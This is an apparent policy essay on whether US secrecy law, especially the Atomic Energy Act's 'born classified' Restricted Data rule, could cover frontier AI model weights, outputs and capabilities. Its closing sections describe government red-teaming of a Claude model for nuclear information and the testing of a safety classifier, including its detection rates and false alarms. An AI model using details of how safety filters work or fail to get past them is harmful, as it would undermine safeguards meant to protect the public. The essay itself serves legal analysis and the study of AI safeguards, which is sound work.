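# Making AI capabilities secret by law: statutory classification and restricted access to frontier models

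## What can be made secret, and who decides

In the United States, information usually becomes a government secret when an official with the right authority judges that disclosing it would harm national security and classifies it. After that, only people whom the government has approved and who need the information for their work may see it. Nuclear weapons information is the best-known exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it is secret from the moment anyone creates it, whether or not an official has looked at it. Lawyers call such information "born classified" or "born secret".

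Some writers have asked whether Congress could treat artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. The paper focuses on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. As of December 2026, the federal government has dealt with these models through presidential orders and agency decisions. A statute that made AI capabilities secret from the moment they were developed would be a large change, though how large would depend on what it covered.

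### The things a rule could cover

A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers produce by training on large amounts of text and other data. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Others publish them for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Zhang and Henderson stress in *AI “Born Secret”?* that nobody can take back a published model if it turns out to contain something dangerous.

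A government might also want to restrict information about a model beyond its weights. Training methods are the algorithms, data choices and engineering tricks used to build the model. They exist partly in documents and partly in the heads of staff, and a rival laboratory may discover the same method independently. Test results record what a model did when given a task, such as breaking into a practice network. Safeguard details describe how the developer stops users from getting dangerous help, whether by training the model to refuse, filtering its answers or watching accounts for abuse. Disclosing a test result can warn defenders as well as attackers, while disclosing exactly how a filter works is useful mainly to people who want to get past it and researchers who want to check it. Weights, methods, test results and safeguard details together make up model information, which is what people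 can write down, copy or leak about a model.

A model's outputs need separate treatment because each use of the model creates a new one. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights themselves may count as the secret if they are published and users can extract a secret from them, but perhaps only the outputs do if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can filter its outputs.

A capability, unlike all of these, is something a model can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. A model may have a capability for months before anyone tests for it. If a government keeps the test report secret, the model can still do what the report describes, and anyone with access to the model may discover this by trying. So a law "classifying a capability" would in practice have to govern what people do, such as publishing a result, copying the weights or opening the model to customers.

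A government can try to keep secret the fact that a model has a capability, even if no document records it. Just Security's *Dispelling Myths*, by former officials of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Department, explains that officials classify information, and that a document carries a marking only because of the information in it. An engineer who learned a classified fact in conversation would have to protect it just as if she had read it.

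### Ordinary classification

The president sets the rules for ordinary classification. They are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which replaced a 1995 order and its amendments and is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across federal agencies, named the order as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026). None of the notices ISOO listed up to 4 November 2026 mentions a replacement.

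Under the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold together:

- The official has "original classification authority". The president and vice president have it, as do the agency heads and officials whom the president designates, and they can delegate it in writing to others.
- The United States government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
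- The information pertains to at least one of eight subjects. These include weapons systems, intelligence activities, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems relating to national security, and weapons of mass destruction.
- The official determines that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

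The expected damage also sets the classification level. Information is Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The former officials writing in Just Security emphasise that an official needs a reasonable expectation of harm, not certainty. But an official who significantly doubts the need to classify information must leave it unclassified.

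The order also requires the classifying official to set a date or event that ends the secrecy. If the official cannot settle on an earlier one, the default is ten years, which the official may extend to 25 if the information is sensitive enough to require it. Later provisions allow exemptions, notably for the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, but the order forbids indefinite classification. Officials may not classify information to hide violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. The last prohibition would apply to AI if an official wanted to shield one developer's methods from domestic rivals without a security reason.

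Officials also may not classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". The order does not define basic research, and the limit no longer applies once the link to national security is clear. It would probably protect a government laboratory's paper on why large models learn faster from some kinds of data, but probably not a paper on getting a model to find unknown flaws in power-grid software, even if the researchers considered it basic. Much AI research lies between these cases, since a general method for training better models also produces models that are better at attacking computers.

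One official's judgement about what is secret can apply to thousands of documents. Agencies write classification guides, which list which elements of a subject are secret and for how long. Staff with no original classification authority then apply the guides to new documents, a practice called derivative classification. Contractors do this too, and the federal regulation for them (in the eCFR) covers personnel who paraphrase classified material or restate it in a new form. Each derivative marking must still be based on an official's original decision.

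Congress's power over this system is disputed. According to the Just Security article, administrations of both parties have held that the president creates, owns and controls classified information, and that Congress and the courts have very little power to intrude. Congress has still passed laws on classification. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* lists the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which President Obama signed in October 2010. The Atomic Energy Act also takes precedence over the order on nuclear information.

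### Why a private laboratory's discovery usually falls outside

Suppose a company trains a model with its own money and finds, in its own tests, that the model can break into a widely used operating system. An official could easily place this finding among the order's eight subjects and describe the damage that would follow if a hostile state learned of it. But the official cannot classify the finding, however dangerous it is, because it fails the ownership condition: the government does not own or control it, and did not produce or pay for it. The finding also falls outside the order's definition of "information", which covers only knowledge or documentary material that the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls.

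Agencies have long worked within this limit. An older Army regulation, *AR 380-5 Chapter II Classification*, included among its limits on classification a provision on the products of non-government research that reveal no classified information. NASA's rule *Proprietary information* covers companies whose proposals NASA declines to fund. If NASA thinks a proposal's contents would deserve classification were they under government jurisdiction, it advises the company why safeguarding would be appropriate, though it may withhold the explanation on security grounds. The company may ignore the advice, at least as far as classification is concerned.

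The order's own penalties have about the same limit. They apply to government officers and employees and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, but not to a company with no tie to the government. They include reprimand, suspension without pay and loss of access to classified information.

A developer's dealings with the government can affect whether its model can be classified. A contractor or grantee that originates information it believes needs classification must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide. This rule would plainly cover a model built under a defence contract. It is much less clear that an agency could use it to classify a commercial model whose developer holds a defence contract for something else, because the model itself must still meet the ownership condition.

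Tests by an agency are simpler because the agency produces the results and can classify them if the other conditions hold. In June 2026, President Trump ordered classified benchmarking of cyber capabilities (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026), which would easily meet the ownership condition. The government's record of a capability could then be secret while the company remained free to publish its own record of the same capability. If the company had used classified test material from the government, however, its write-up would carry that material's classification.

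The case is harder when a developer gives an agency a copy of its weights to examine. The order does not define "control", so an official might argue that the copy on the agency's computers is under government control and can therefore be classified. That argument seems hard to extend to the original on the developer's servers.

ISOO's recent guidance does not suggest a wider reading. Its March notice on AI (ISOO, 2026) forbids agency staff to enter classified information into AI systems that are not accredited for it, but does not address whether a private model could itself be classified.

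### Restricting information and restricting use

A government that cannot make a capability secret may still be able to limit who uses it. Mark and Scher write that classifying AI research would stop researchers from publishing certain findings until the government declassified them. Approval regulation would instead require a developer to show that a model is safe before training it, releasing its weights or offering it through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. This would not require secrecy, just as a regulator can ground an uncertified airliner without making its design secret. Mark and Scher compare approval to the certification of aircraft, the testing of new drugs and the licensing of nuclear reactors.

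Information about a model and use of the model can be restricted separately. Everyone may know that a model exists, who made it and how well it scores at finding software flaws, while the developer lets only a few dozen vetted organisations use it. Conversely, a developer may publish a model's weights but keep its training methods secret, so that anyone can use the model but few people know how to build another.

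Secrecy and limits on use also fail differently. Once a secret is out, a government can punish the leaker but can hardly make readers forget it. A limit on use is easier to adjust as long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can close an account or admit a new user the same day. Weights fall into both categories, because they are information that someone can copy, and a copy gives its holder the ability to use the model. A rule about weights therefore controls more than a rule about test reports, and a theft of weights does more damage than a leaked report of the same capability.

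### Three approaches

A legislature could go beyond ordinary classification in three main ways. It could make a subject born classified, as Congress did with Restricted Data, the Atomic Energy Act's category of nuclear information. It could create a statutory category, naming a kind of sensitive information in a law and leaving an agency to define it in detail, usually without full classification. Or it could authorize officials to issue case-by-case orders, each restricting one item, model or company.

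| Approach | What triggers the restriction | Who decides | When it attaches | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born classified | The information fits a definition in a statute | Congress, in advance; no official decides on the individual item | At creation, whoever the creator is | Officials release the information under the statute's procedure |
| Statutory category | The information belongs to a kind that Congress named and an agency defined | Congress chooses the subject; the agency draws the boundary | When the information meets the agency's definition | The agency narrows its definition or Congress changes the law |
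| Case-by-case order | An official makes a finding about one item, model or company | The official to whom Congress gave the power | When the order takes effect | The order expires or the official withdraws it |

Ordinary classification is closest to the case-by-case order, since both require somebody to decide before anything becomes secret. Zhang and Henderson describe its secrets as "born in the open" for that reason. The important difference is that a case-by-case order backed by statute can bind a private company over information the company produced itself.

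A Pentagon proposal from the summer of 2026 also shows the value of a statute. Under an executive order, agencies label sensitive but unclassified material Controlled Unclassified Information. As CBS News reported in *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*, the label does not let an agency refuse a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that entitles the public to see government records. The agency needs one of the Act's exemptions to do that. The Pentagon therefore asked Congress for a law that would let it withhold some of this material when it judged that the harm of disclosure outweighed the public interest.

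Of the three approaches, only born-classified status takes effect without an official first identifying the information. This makes it attractive for a fast-moving technology, because there is no dangerous gap between a discovery and its restriction. It also makes the discoverer responsible for recognizing what is classified. A researcher who sees a surprising test result would have to work out, before showing it to a colleague, whether it fits a definition that Congress wrote years earlier.

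## How the Atomic Energy Act makes information secret at birth

In 1946, Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act, which moved the US atomic programme from the Army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Act also created Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information that is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists. Congress replaced the Act in 1954 but kept the category, which the Department of Energy now administers. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American classification, no other kind of information is born classified.

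### Why Congress chose such a strict rule

Physicists began keeping fission research secret before the government did. In February 1939 Leo Szilard began asking colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold results that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. He failed that year, but from June 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit reviewed American papers on fission before publication. Quist thinks the most important paper withheld was probably one showing that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements of graphite, wrongly rejected it and turned to heavy water, but they could never obtain enough.

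After the war, Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Act would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Congress found the two hard to separate. Members also worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak, especially after news of Soviet spying in early 1946. The final Act controlled nearly all atomic-energy information. According to Quist, Congress had concluded that atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable.

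### What counts as Restricted Data

Section 11y of the 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium and certain kinds of uranium; or
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The definition excludes data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. It does not require that the government own the data or that an official find that disclosure would do harm. A company's laboratory notebook can therefore contain Restricted Data even if the company has never dealt with the government. In Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), Steven Aftergood imagined a citizen who thinks of a weapon design and scribbles it on a napkin. The government could, at least hypothetically, claim a right to seize the napkin.

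Quist points out that the Act forbids passing Restricted Data to people not authorized to receive it, but does not forbid creating it. An inventor without a clearance might still lose the right to keep her own work.

Taken literally, the energy clause covers much of what a reactor engineer learns as a student. This material can circulate because officials have declassified much of the field. The department's current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, list subjects that officials should generally presume to be unclassified, including basic science, civilian power reactors and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear materials. The rules also list subjects that officials should presume to be Restricted Data, such as detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear materials. The presumption for civilian reactors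 expressly excludes uranium enrichment technology. Officials may depart from either list if the case for a particular piece of information is strong enough.

### From discovery to decision

Nuclear information in theory becomes secret without any official acting, but in practice the department's rules provide for a decision. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information fitting the definition is classified until the director of the department's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination".

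The director weighs seven criteria. One is whether the information is already so widely known among informed observers that keeping it secret would make the classification system less credible. Others include how much publication would help an adversary or a terrorist get a nuclear weapon, and how much it would benefit public discussion or economic growth. The director may classify the information only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security", and may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need.

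This looks much more like ordinary classification than the phrase "born classified" suggests. Quist objected to an earlier (1998) version of the rules for that reason. He argued that if the statute itself makes information Restricted Data, the department has nothing to classify and can only find that the information fits the definition and then, if it wishes, declassify it at once. He doubted that the Act lets officials settle the matter by asking whether they have significant doubt.

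The difference matters most before officials have decided whether to classify a discovery. At that stage, a private discoverer is usually free to publish under ordinary classification, but under the Atomic Energy Act the government already presumes her information to be secret.

Under the rules, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify information that someone generated privately, without a government contract. They must do so in writing and may not delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, though the notice need not reveal any details. Secrecy News traced this rule to 1998, when the department responded to public interest groups that objected to the whole idea of private Restricted Data. It is not clear from the rules whether a private discovery is secret before one of the two officials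 signs the decision. The statute suggests that it is, while the wording of the rule suggests that secrecy begins with the signature.

The department could also drop this protection, because it is in a regulation. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule under which its nuclear classification regulations would expire after five years unless it extended them. It withdrew the rule in July after adverse comments (Foley & Lardner, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*, 2026), but it could still act on a companion proposal with the same goal. If the regulations lapsed, the statute would still make Restricted Data secret, but it would not require the Secretary's personal decision.

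### Who may receive it

Since 1946, anyone who wants access to Restricted Data has needed a security clearance. In the early years, private persons generally got access only if they needed it for defence work. In 1951 the Commission began letting companies join study groups on atomic energy, and there were 18 by December 1954.

The 1954 Act anticipated a commercial nuclear industry but did not expressly give companies access to Restricted Data for commercial purposes. In April 1955 the Commission used its administrative powers to create access permits, which let holders use Restricted Data about civil uses of atomic energy in their business, trade or profession. It also created a limited "L" clearance for people who needed only Confidential atomic information. Access to everything else still required a full "Q" clearance.

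### Crimes and injunctions

The criminal provisions are narrower than the definition. Under section 224, a person who communicates Restricted Data faces up to life imprisonment if they intend to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation, and up to ten years if they merely have "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to do so. Section 225 covers acquiring Restricted Data and section 226 covers tampering with it, but both require intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

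Section 227 applies to insiders, including current and former government employees, contractors and licensees. Prosecutors need to show only that an insider knowingly gave data to an unauthorised person and knew, or had reason to believe, that it was Restricted Data. The penalty is a fine.

A researcher with no government ties who published her own discovery would therefore mainly have to worry about section 224. To convict her, prosecutors would have to prove what she intended or had reason to believe, as well as the information's status. Section 232 also lets the government ask a federal court to stop a person who is about to violate the Act.

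### What changed in 1954

In 1954, Congress added the design of weapons to the definition but otherwise barely changed it. It made larger changes to the rules for removing information from the category.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons information covered | Manufacture and use | Design, manufacture and use |
| Test for declassification | Publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security | Publication would not pose an undue risk to the common defence and security |
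| Stated reasons to spread information | Scientific progress | Scientific and industrial progress, public understanding and a larger fund of technical information |
| Private industry | Access mainly for defence work | Access for commercial work, through the Commission's permits |
| Other countries | Help with reactors treated as help with weapons | Help with reactors allowed, with safeguards against military use |

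The new test for declassification gave officials room for judgement. Suppose a fact about reactor fuel would help American utilities a great deal and a foreign weapons programme very slightly. That slight help could be enough to keep the fact secret under the 1946 test, but the 1954 test let officials release it if they thought the risk acceptable.

Section 142 also requires a continuous review of what can be released. The department reviews its classification guides at least once every five years, and any member of the public may propose information for declassification. But Restricted Data has no expiry date, whereas an official who classifies information under the executive order must set one, and it keeps its status even if it leaks. People with access may not even comment on suspected Restricted Data that appears in the open literature, because a comment could confirm that it is accurate.

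Some information leaves the Restricted Data category without becoming public. Section 142 lets the Energy and Defense Departments jointly remove data that relates primarily to the military use of atomic weapons. The data becomes Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified but open to military personnel with ordinary military clearances. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*, Energy Secretary Steven Chu told Congress in 2011 that some sensitive design information had been placed in this second category with too little protection. The law at the time did not let the departments move it back, but the statute now allows them to return weapon design information to Restricted Data if both agree. Aftergood (2012), in *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info*, expected the change to make almost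 no immediate difference to the public, which could see neither category.

### The Progressive case

Quist found only one case in which the government sued to enforce the rule against a private party who refused to comply. The defendants were The Progressive magazine, two of its editors and Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons who later described himself as a nuclear weapons abolitionist (Morland, 2005). In February 1979, Morland finished an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", which described how a hydrogen bomb works. According to an EBSCO reference article, he used unclassified sources.

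According to Judge Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the magazine's managing editor sent the article to the Energy Department on 27 February and asked it to check the technical details. Officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data, classified as Secret. On 1 March the department's general counsel telephoned the magazine and asked it not to publish. The next day another official told the magazine that the department wanted to stop only the secret passages, and offered to help rewrite them. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Warren temporarily barred publication.

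The defendants argued that the article contained only what any diligent person could find, and that other countries already had the information or could get it. The government replied that a core of the article had never been published. It went further and argued that a writer could turn public facts into a secret by selecting and combining them, and that the government could classify and censor the combination if it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Under this argument, even if a fact was public or officials had declassified it, the court still had to compare the practical effect of the earlier disclosures with that of the new one.

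Warren agreed with much of this. He found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not in the public realm. The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn, for the government, that the public literature did not reveal the design. The defence's evidence drew on an article Bethe had written about the hydrogen bomb. Warren also gave weight to the skill needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and guess correctly. His example was G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine, which very few other people could have done.

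The judge thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industrial base and many skilled people. Only five countries then had the weapon, some 26 years after the first American test, and he thought even delaying others was valuable.

On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, which barred publication until the case was decided. To his knowledge, it was the first prior restraint of its kind in American history. His main reason was that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war, whereas wrongly stopping it would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but in a way that a later court could correct.

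Warren also had to deal with the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. He noted that the study was historical and that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. The "most vital difference", he said, was that Congress had passed a specific statute on Restricted Data. Yet he concluded that the likely harm would have justified an injunction even without the statute, so it is unclear from his ruling how much the injunction depended on the Act.

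The defendants appealed, but the appeals court never ruled on whether the injunction was lawful. Other newspapers published the information, and the government dropped the case. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* dates the article's publication to November 1979. The editors of The Progressive said in that issue that they had printed the article exactly as Morland wrote it, including its technical errors. They claimed that the attempt to suppress it had led to the disclosure of far more technical information than it contained. They had an interest in saying so, but the injunction did not keep the information secret for even a year.

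The case settled very little law. One trial judge found that the government would probably win, and no higher court reviewed his reasoning. Courts have still not resolved whether the First Amendment allows the government to apply the Act to someone who has never had access to classified information, or whether a combination of public facts can be Restricted Data.

Morland's case was also an odd test of whether information can be born classified, because he had reconstructed an existing secret. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has pointed out that disputes like his concerned information that the government had already generated and classified. A company's new discovery is a harder case, because a court has no existing secret to compare it with.

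### Private work outside the courtroom

Most private parties have complied with officials' requests. In March 1950 the Commission asked Scientific American to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb, also by Bethe. According to Quist, the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges. The companies had started the work under access permits, and all four stopped.

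The Commission sometimes asked for information before it knew what private researchers had found. In 1972 it published a notice telling "any person" working on ways to separate isotopes to report whenever a process had been shown to work, so that it could advise on classification. A born-classified rule probably has to work in much the same way in any field where private laboratories do much of the research, because officials cannot protect a discovery they have not heard of.

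The clearest case of the government classifying a new private invention is SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing it since 1992, and the American company USEC bought rights to it in 1996. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (June 2001) announced that the Secretary had classified parts of it as Restricted Data, the first use of the 1998 procedure. A department official told Secrecy News that the classification process had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the decision.

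SILEX does not fit the idea of secrecy at birth very well. Nine years passed between the start of the work and the announcement. If the classified elements met the statutory definition, they had been Restricted Data since someone first thought of them, but the notice describes their classification as a decision by the Secretary. American law also had limited reach over the inventor, a foreign company. Silex Systems' *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology* describes the classification as a joint step by the American and Australian governments, taken a year after the two countries signed a cooperation agreement.

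Classification did not stop development of the technology either. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a SILEX plant in North Carolina, over objections from arms control groups. The secrecy seems to have been meant to keep the details from spreading while approved companies kept developing the process.

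The government has classified privately generated information in at least one case besides SILEX, which the Federation had called the only one before correcting itself. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the department's Office of Classification, knew of at least one other case, involving a different form of laser enrichment. His predecessor, Bryan Siebert, recalled that officials had also considered some of the private company KMS Fusion's laser fusion technology to be classified in the early 1970s. Weston-Dawkes added that there was "a long history" of officials approaching people in the private sector about work that needed review.

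Popular accounts often cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who wrote a paper on how to design an atomic bomb in the 1970s, as another example, and many claim that the government classified his paper. Neither official mentioned him in the Federation's account, and the claim should be treated as unconfirmed. "Classified" is also ambiguous here, because an original bomb design could fall within section 11y without any official having read it. The paper might therefore have contained Restricted Data even if nobody ever stamped it secret. If Phillips used only declassified facts, whether it did would depend on the theory about combining public facts that the Progressive case left unresolved.

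The known record consists of one lawsuit and a few classifications and requests. There were probably more requests, because a company that complies quietly leaves little evidence. This makes it hard to say whether the rule worked because people accepted it or because they expected to lose in court.

### Did it slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

Mark and Scher suggest that the rule may have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine states are confirmed to have them, and there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state group having one. They concede that the success of born secrecy "may be indirect".

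The graphite paper is better evidence that secrecy can slow a rival, since we know what the German scientists lacked and what they did instead. But the physicists withheld it voluntarily, six years before the first Act. Withholding the American result also mattered only because the Germans had measured graphite incorrectly.

The low number of nuclear states is much weaker evidence. A country that wants a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, large factories and skilled engineers, as Warren recognised. Treaties, alliances and inspections have also discouraged countries from trying. Nobody can know how many more states would have succeeded if publication had been open. Yet from 1954 the United States also helped other countries build reactors and relied on safeguards to prevent military use, although, as Quist notes, people generally accepted that a country with reactors would gain the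 capability to make weapons.

Even if secrecy slowed the spread of weapons, the born-classified rule may not account for most of the effect. Government laboratories and their contractors produced most weapon designs, and ordinary classification could have covered those. The rule added control over information that private people produced on their own, so its benefit depends mostly on cases such as the centrifuge companies and SILEX. It is not known whether a foreign programme would have gained much from their work.

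## Whether nuclear secrecy law already covers AI models

The definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who or what produces the information, so the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to text that an AI model writes. Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, argue that it does, and that it may also apply to some models' weights. No court appears to have ruled on their argument.

### Outputs

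Zhang and Henderson think that if a chatbot gives a user working instructions for building a nuclear weapon, the answer may well communicate Restricted Data, even if the model put it together entirely from public sources. They rely on the government's argument in the Progressive case that a new combination of public facts can be secret. Language models combine public material in this way all the time. Zhang and Henderson add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could evaluate a suspect model's outputs by subpoenaing its developer.

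The argument is strongest when an answer reproduces a secret the government already holds, because officials can compare the two. A new design is a harder case because the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy would have to classify it personally, and two people probably could not do this for a product that generates answers continuously.

Models also generate false information. The statutory definition does not mention accuracy, and Judge Warren blocked publication of an article that its editors later acknowledged contained technical errors. But a wrong answer is usually less dangerous than a right one, and only someone with a clearance could reliably tell which is which.

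It is also unclear who communicates the data. Zhang and Henderson write of holding a model liable, but the Act's penalties apply to people and companies. When a developer runs the model, its servers send the answer to the user, although no employee has read it. When a user runs an open-weight model on her own computer, she creates the Restricted Data herself, which Quist thought the Act does not forbid. The developer supplied only the weights, so its liability depends on whether the weights themselves are Restricted Data.

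### Weights

Zhang and Henderson think that published weights might be born classified if users can extract nuclear information from them. If the model is closed, meaning the developer runs it on its own servers behind a filter, perhaps only its outputs would be born classified. Weights would become classified when training encoded the information in them, and the classification might cover only the particular weights that hold it.

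The Act covers "data", and model weights may not qualify because nobody can open the file and read a bomb design in it. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft in the U.S. House, defines an AI model as the weights that specify a mathematical function from inputs to predictions. This makes a model sound more like a procedure than a record, but a 2026 draft is weak evidence of what Congress meant by "data" in 1954. The government could also reply that an encrypted bomb design is surely still Restricted Data, even though nobody can read the encrypted file by eye.

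That comparison works well for a model that will repeat a leaked secret from its training text, but badly for one that learned only public physics and can reason its way to a design, because nobody put that design in the file. A good physicist might be able to do the same, and few people would say that her brain contained Restricted Data beforehand. If weights count as secret because someone could get a secret out of them with enough effort, it is hard to explain why a shelf of textbooks does not. Zhang and Henderson see part of this problem when they say that AI systems capable of doing research on their own raise the question of when combined information becomes classified.

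Restricting only the weights that encode secret nuclear information would probably not help much. Training spreads what a model learns across many weights, most of which also serve other purposes, so in practice the government would have to restrict the whole file of weights.

Another problem with distinguishing between open and closed models is that information does not normally stop being classified because its holder has secured it. If a closed model's weights contain Restricted Data, a filter between the model and its customers reduces the danger, but every engineer with access to the weights would still need a clearance. Publishing weights that contain no Restricted Data does not make them Restricted Data. Treating open weights more strictly makes sense as policy, since nobody can recall them, but the statute offers little basis for it. Zhang and Henderson also describe safeguards added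 after training as "fairly porous", so under their test some closed models might be born classified too.

### Intent, and the weight of one injunction

Few developers intend to injure the United States, so to convict one under section 224, prosecutors would almost certainly have to rely on the "reason to believe" test. Zhang and Henderson offer two arguments that prosecutors could meet it. The first is that Warren, once he had found the article dangerous, seemed to assume that the magazine had the required reason to believe. The second is that developers have warned about their own products. In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the world was "substantially closer" to real risks from AI in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

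These arguments seem weak. The editors of The Progressive knew what their article said, and the department had told them that parts of it were Restricted Data. A developer usually hasn't seen the answer at issue. A warning that models may some day help weapon-makers is also not the same as having reason to believe that someone will use particular data against the United States. The government would have a much better case if officials had shown the developer the problem before it published the weights.

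Using public warnings as evidence would also reward companies for not testing their models' nuclear capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) states that the company does not evaluate nuclear or radiological capabilities. It rates the risk of malicious use as generally low, citing strong existing controls against the spread of weapons. Under Zhang and Henderson's theory, a company with that policy could be legally safer than one that tested its models and published its concerns.

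The Progressive ruling gives little support to the claim that nuclear secrecy law already covers AI models. Zhang and Henderson concede that it is not binding. Warren was ruling only on a preliminary injunction, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. His order stopped one article, but an order against a model could block all its harmless uses, so a judge who balanced the harms as Warren did might refuse it, even without considering whether weights are speech. Zhang and Henderson also cite the case of a Princeton student whose bomb paper the government supposedly classified, but this is unconfirmed.

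A criminal case against a developer therefore looks unlikely. The government seems more likely to go to court to block the release of a model's weights after government scientists have extracted an existing weapons secret from it.

### Testing for secrets the developer may not know

The Act has a more immediate effect on testing. To find out whether a model can reveal a weapons secret, a tester needs a question that would elicit it and the correct answer to grade against. Either may be Restricted Data. A company employee without a clearance can ask about anything in the public literature, but when an answer goes beyond it, she cannot tell a real design detail from an invented one. The government may not give her the correct answer, and a cleared colleague who confirmed that the model was right would be disclosing the secret. A developer without clearances therefore cannot lawfully write or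 grade the most revealing questions.

Developers can do part of this testing with outside experts. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics, whom it screened for experience in industry and government. It had them question a version of its o1 model that it had not trained to refuse. Such specialists can judge how well a model reasons about nuclear engineering. But any who had once held a clearance could not have told OpenAI that an answer matched a classified design.

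Anthropic instead let people who already knew nuclear secrets test its models. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment since April 2024. The agency's staff did "red teaming", deliberately trying to get harmful answers out of the model. In October 2024, President Biden directed the Energy Department, in his *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, to develop such testing for AI models generally, including tests that use Restricted Data.

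The agency and the company then built a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the process. After a year of red teaming, the NNSA listed signs that distinguish a conversation about weapons development from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic, whose staff turned the list into the classifier. Because the agency could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, which Anthropic generated from examples the agency supplied. The NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

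In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* put the number of prompts at more than 300. If the percentages come from a set of about that size, only about 80 prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a nearly even chance of flagging none of those 80. In real use, where almost all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, the same error rate could produce many more false alarms than correct detections.

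Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. During a period of Middle East news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to August 2025. Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

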